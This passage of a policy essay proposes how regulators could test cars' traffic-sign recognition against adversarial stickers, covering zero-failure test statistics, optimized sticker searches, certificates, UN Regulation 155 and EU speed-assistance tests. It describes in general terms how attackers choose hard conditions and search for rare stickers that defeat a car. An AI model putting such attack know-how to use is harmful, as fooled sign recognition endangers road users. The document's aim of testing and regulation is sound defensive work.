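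The result also depends on the mix of conditions in the test. If low sun behind the sign makes the car fail every time, but occurs in only 0.5% of test approaches, the car still has a 22% chance of passing all 299. At a junction that faces the sunset, the same car could miss the stop sign every clear evening. An attacker can choose that junction, so the laboratory should separately test the conditions it considers most difficult rather than rely on an average.

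### Stickers that nobody tried

Testing a car on many approaches with one sticker reveals very little about how it would handle other stickers. Using a new random sticker each time can still miss the harmful ones, and an attacker needs only one of those. If one allowed sticker in a thousand defeats the car, a test with 299 random stickers has a 74% chance of including no harmful ones. The zero-failure bound would then correctly put the share of random stickers that defeat the car below 1%.

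An optimized search is designed to find these rare stickers. The example therefore applies the 299 approaches to stickers selected by a search, so that the road test can measure how often the worst of them works in real conditions. But the search takes place mostly in simulation, and the most harmful sticker there may not be the most harmful in print. A laboratory can reduce this risk by printing the ten or twenty best candidates, making a few approaches with each, and selecting the worst for the full test. It should leave those early approaches out of the full test's count, because the stickers that caused the most failures in them will have done so partly by chance.

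Certificates cover stickers that no search would find, but those that Saxena and colleagues obtained for traffic signs cover only one small square, so they can't replace the search in an example with two stickers and a 10% limit. A manufacturer could still submit certificates for smaller stickers, so that the laboratory could concentrate on larger ones. Each certificate applies to a single image, so the laboratory would need certificates for images taken by the car's own camera throughout its approach to the sign.

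The requirement should also specify what happens if someone later finds a sticker within the limits that defeats an approved car. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to report to the authority at least once a year on new cyberattacks and to confirm that their protective measures still work. If the regulation covers stickers, manufacturers could repeat the search with current methods and include the results in this report.

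### Where the requirement could go

Adding stickers to the EU speed-assistance tests would require changing the rule that test signs must be undamaged and uncovered. The Commission could keep the present tests and add a second group of signs with stickers from a stated allowed set. The existing rules fix the deadline for displaying the limit and the basic viewing conditions, so the addition could be fairly short. However, speed limit signs are a difficult place to start because a small sticker can make one sign identical to another, and the legibility check would exclude some of the most effective attacks.

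Regulators could begin without new legislation by using UN Regulation 155. Before an authority first grants approvals under the regulation, and whenever it changes its criteria, it has to share its test methods with the other authorities in enough detail to show what minimum performance it requires. They have 14 days to comment. If they can't resolve a disagreement, a UN working party agrees on a common interpretation, which every authority then has to apply. One authority could therefore include a sticker limit in its criteria, and the others would have to accept it or explain their objections. This works only if they agree that the regulation covers altered signs.

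National agencies may supply the technical details. In *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022), the BSI said that standards and methods for the risks specific to AI in vehicles were still missing, and it regards the project's results as a first step towards a Technical Guideline. The follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, is meant to produce concrete test criteria, according to the trade publication B2B Cyber Security. For sign recognition, those criteria would need to include a sticker size, the permitted positions and a minimum search effort.
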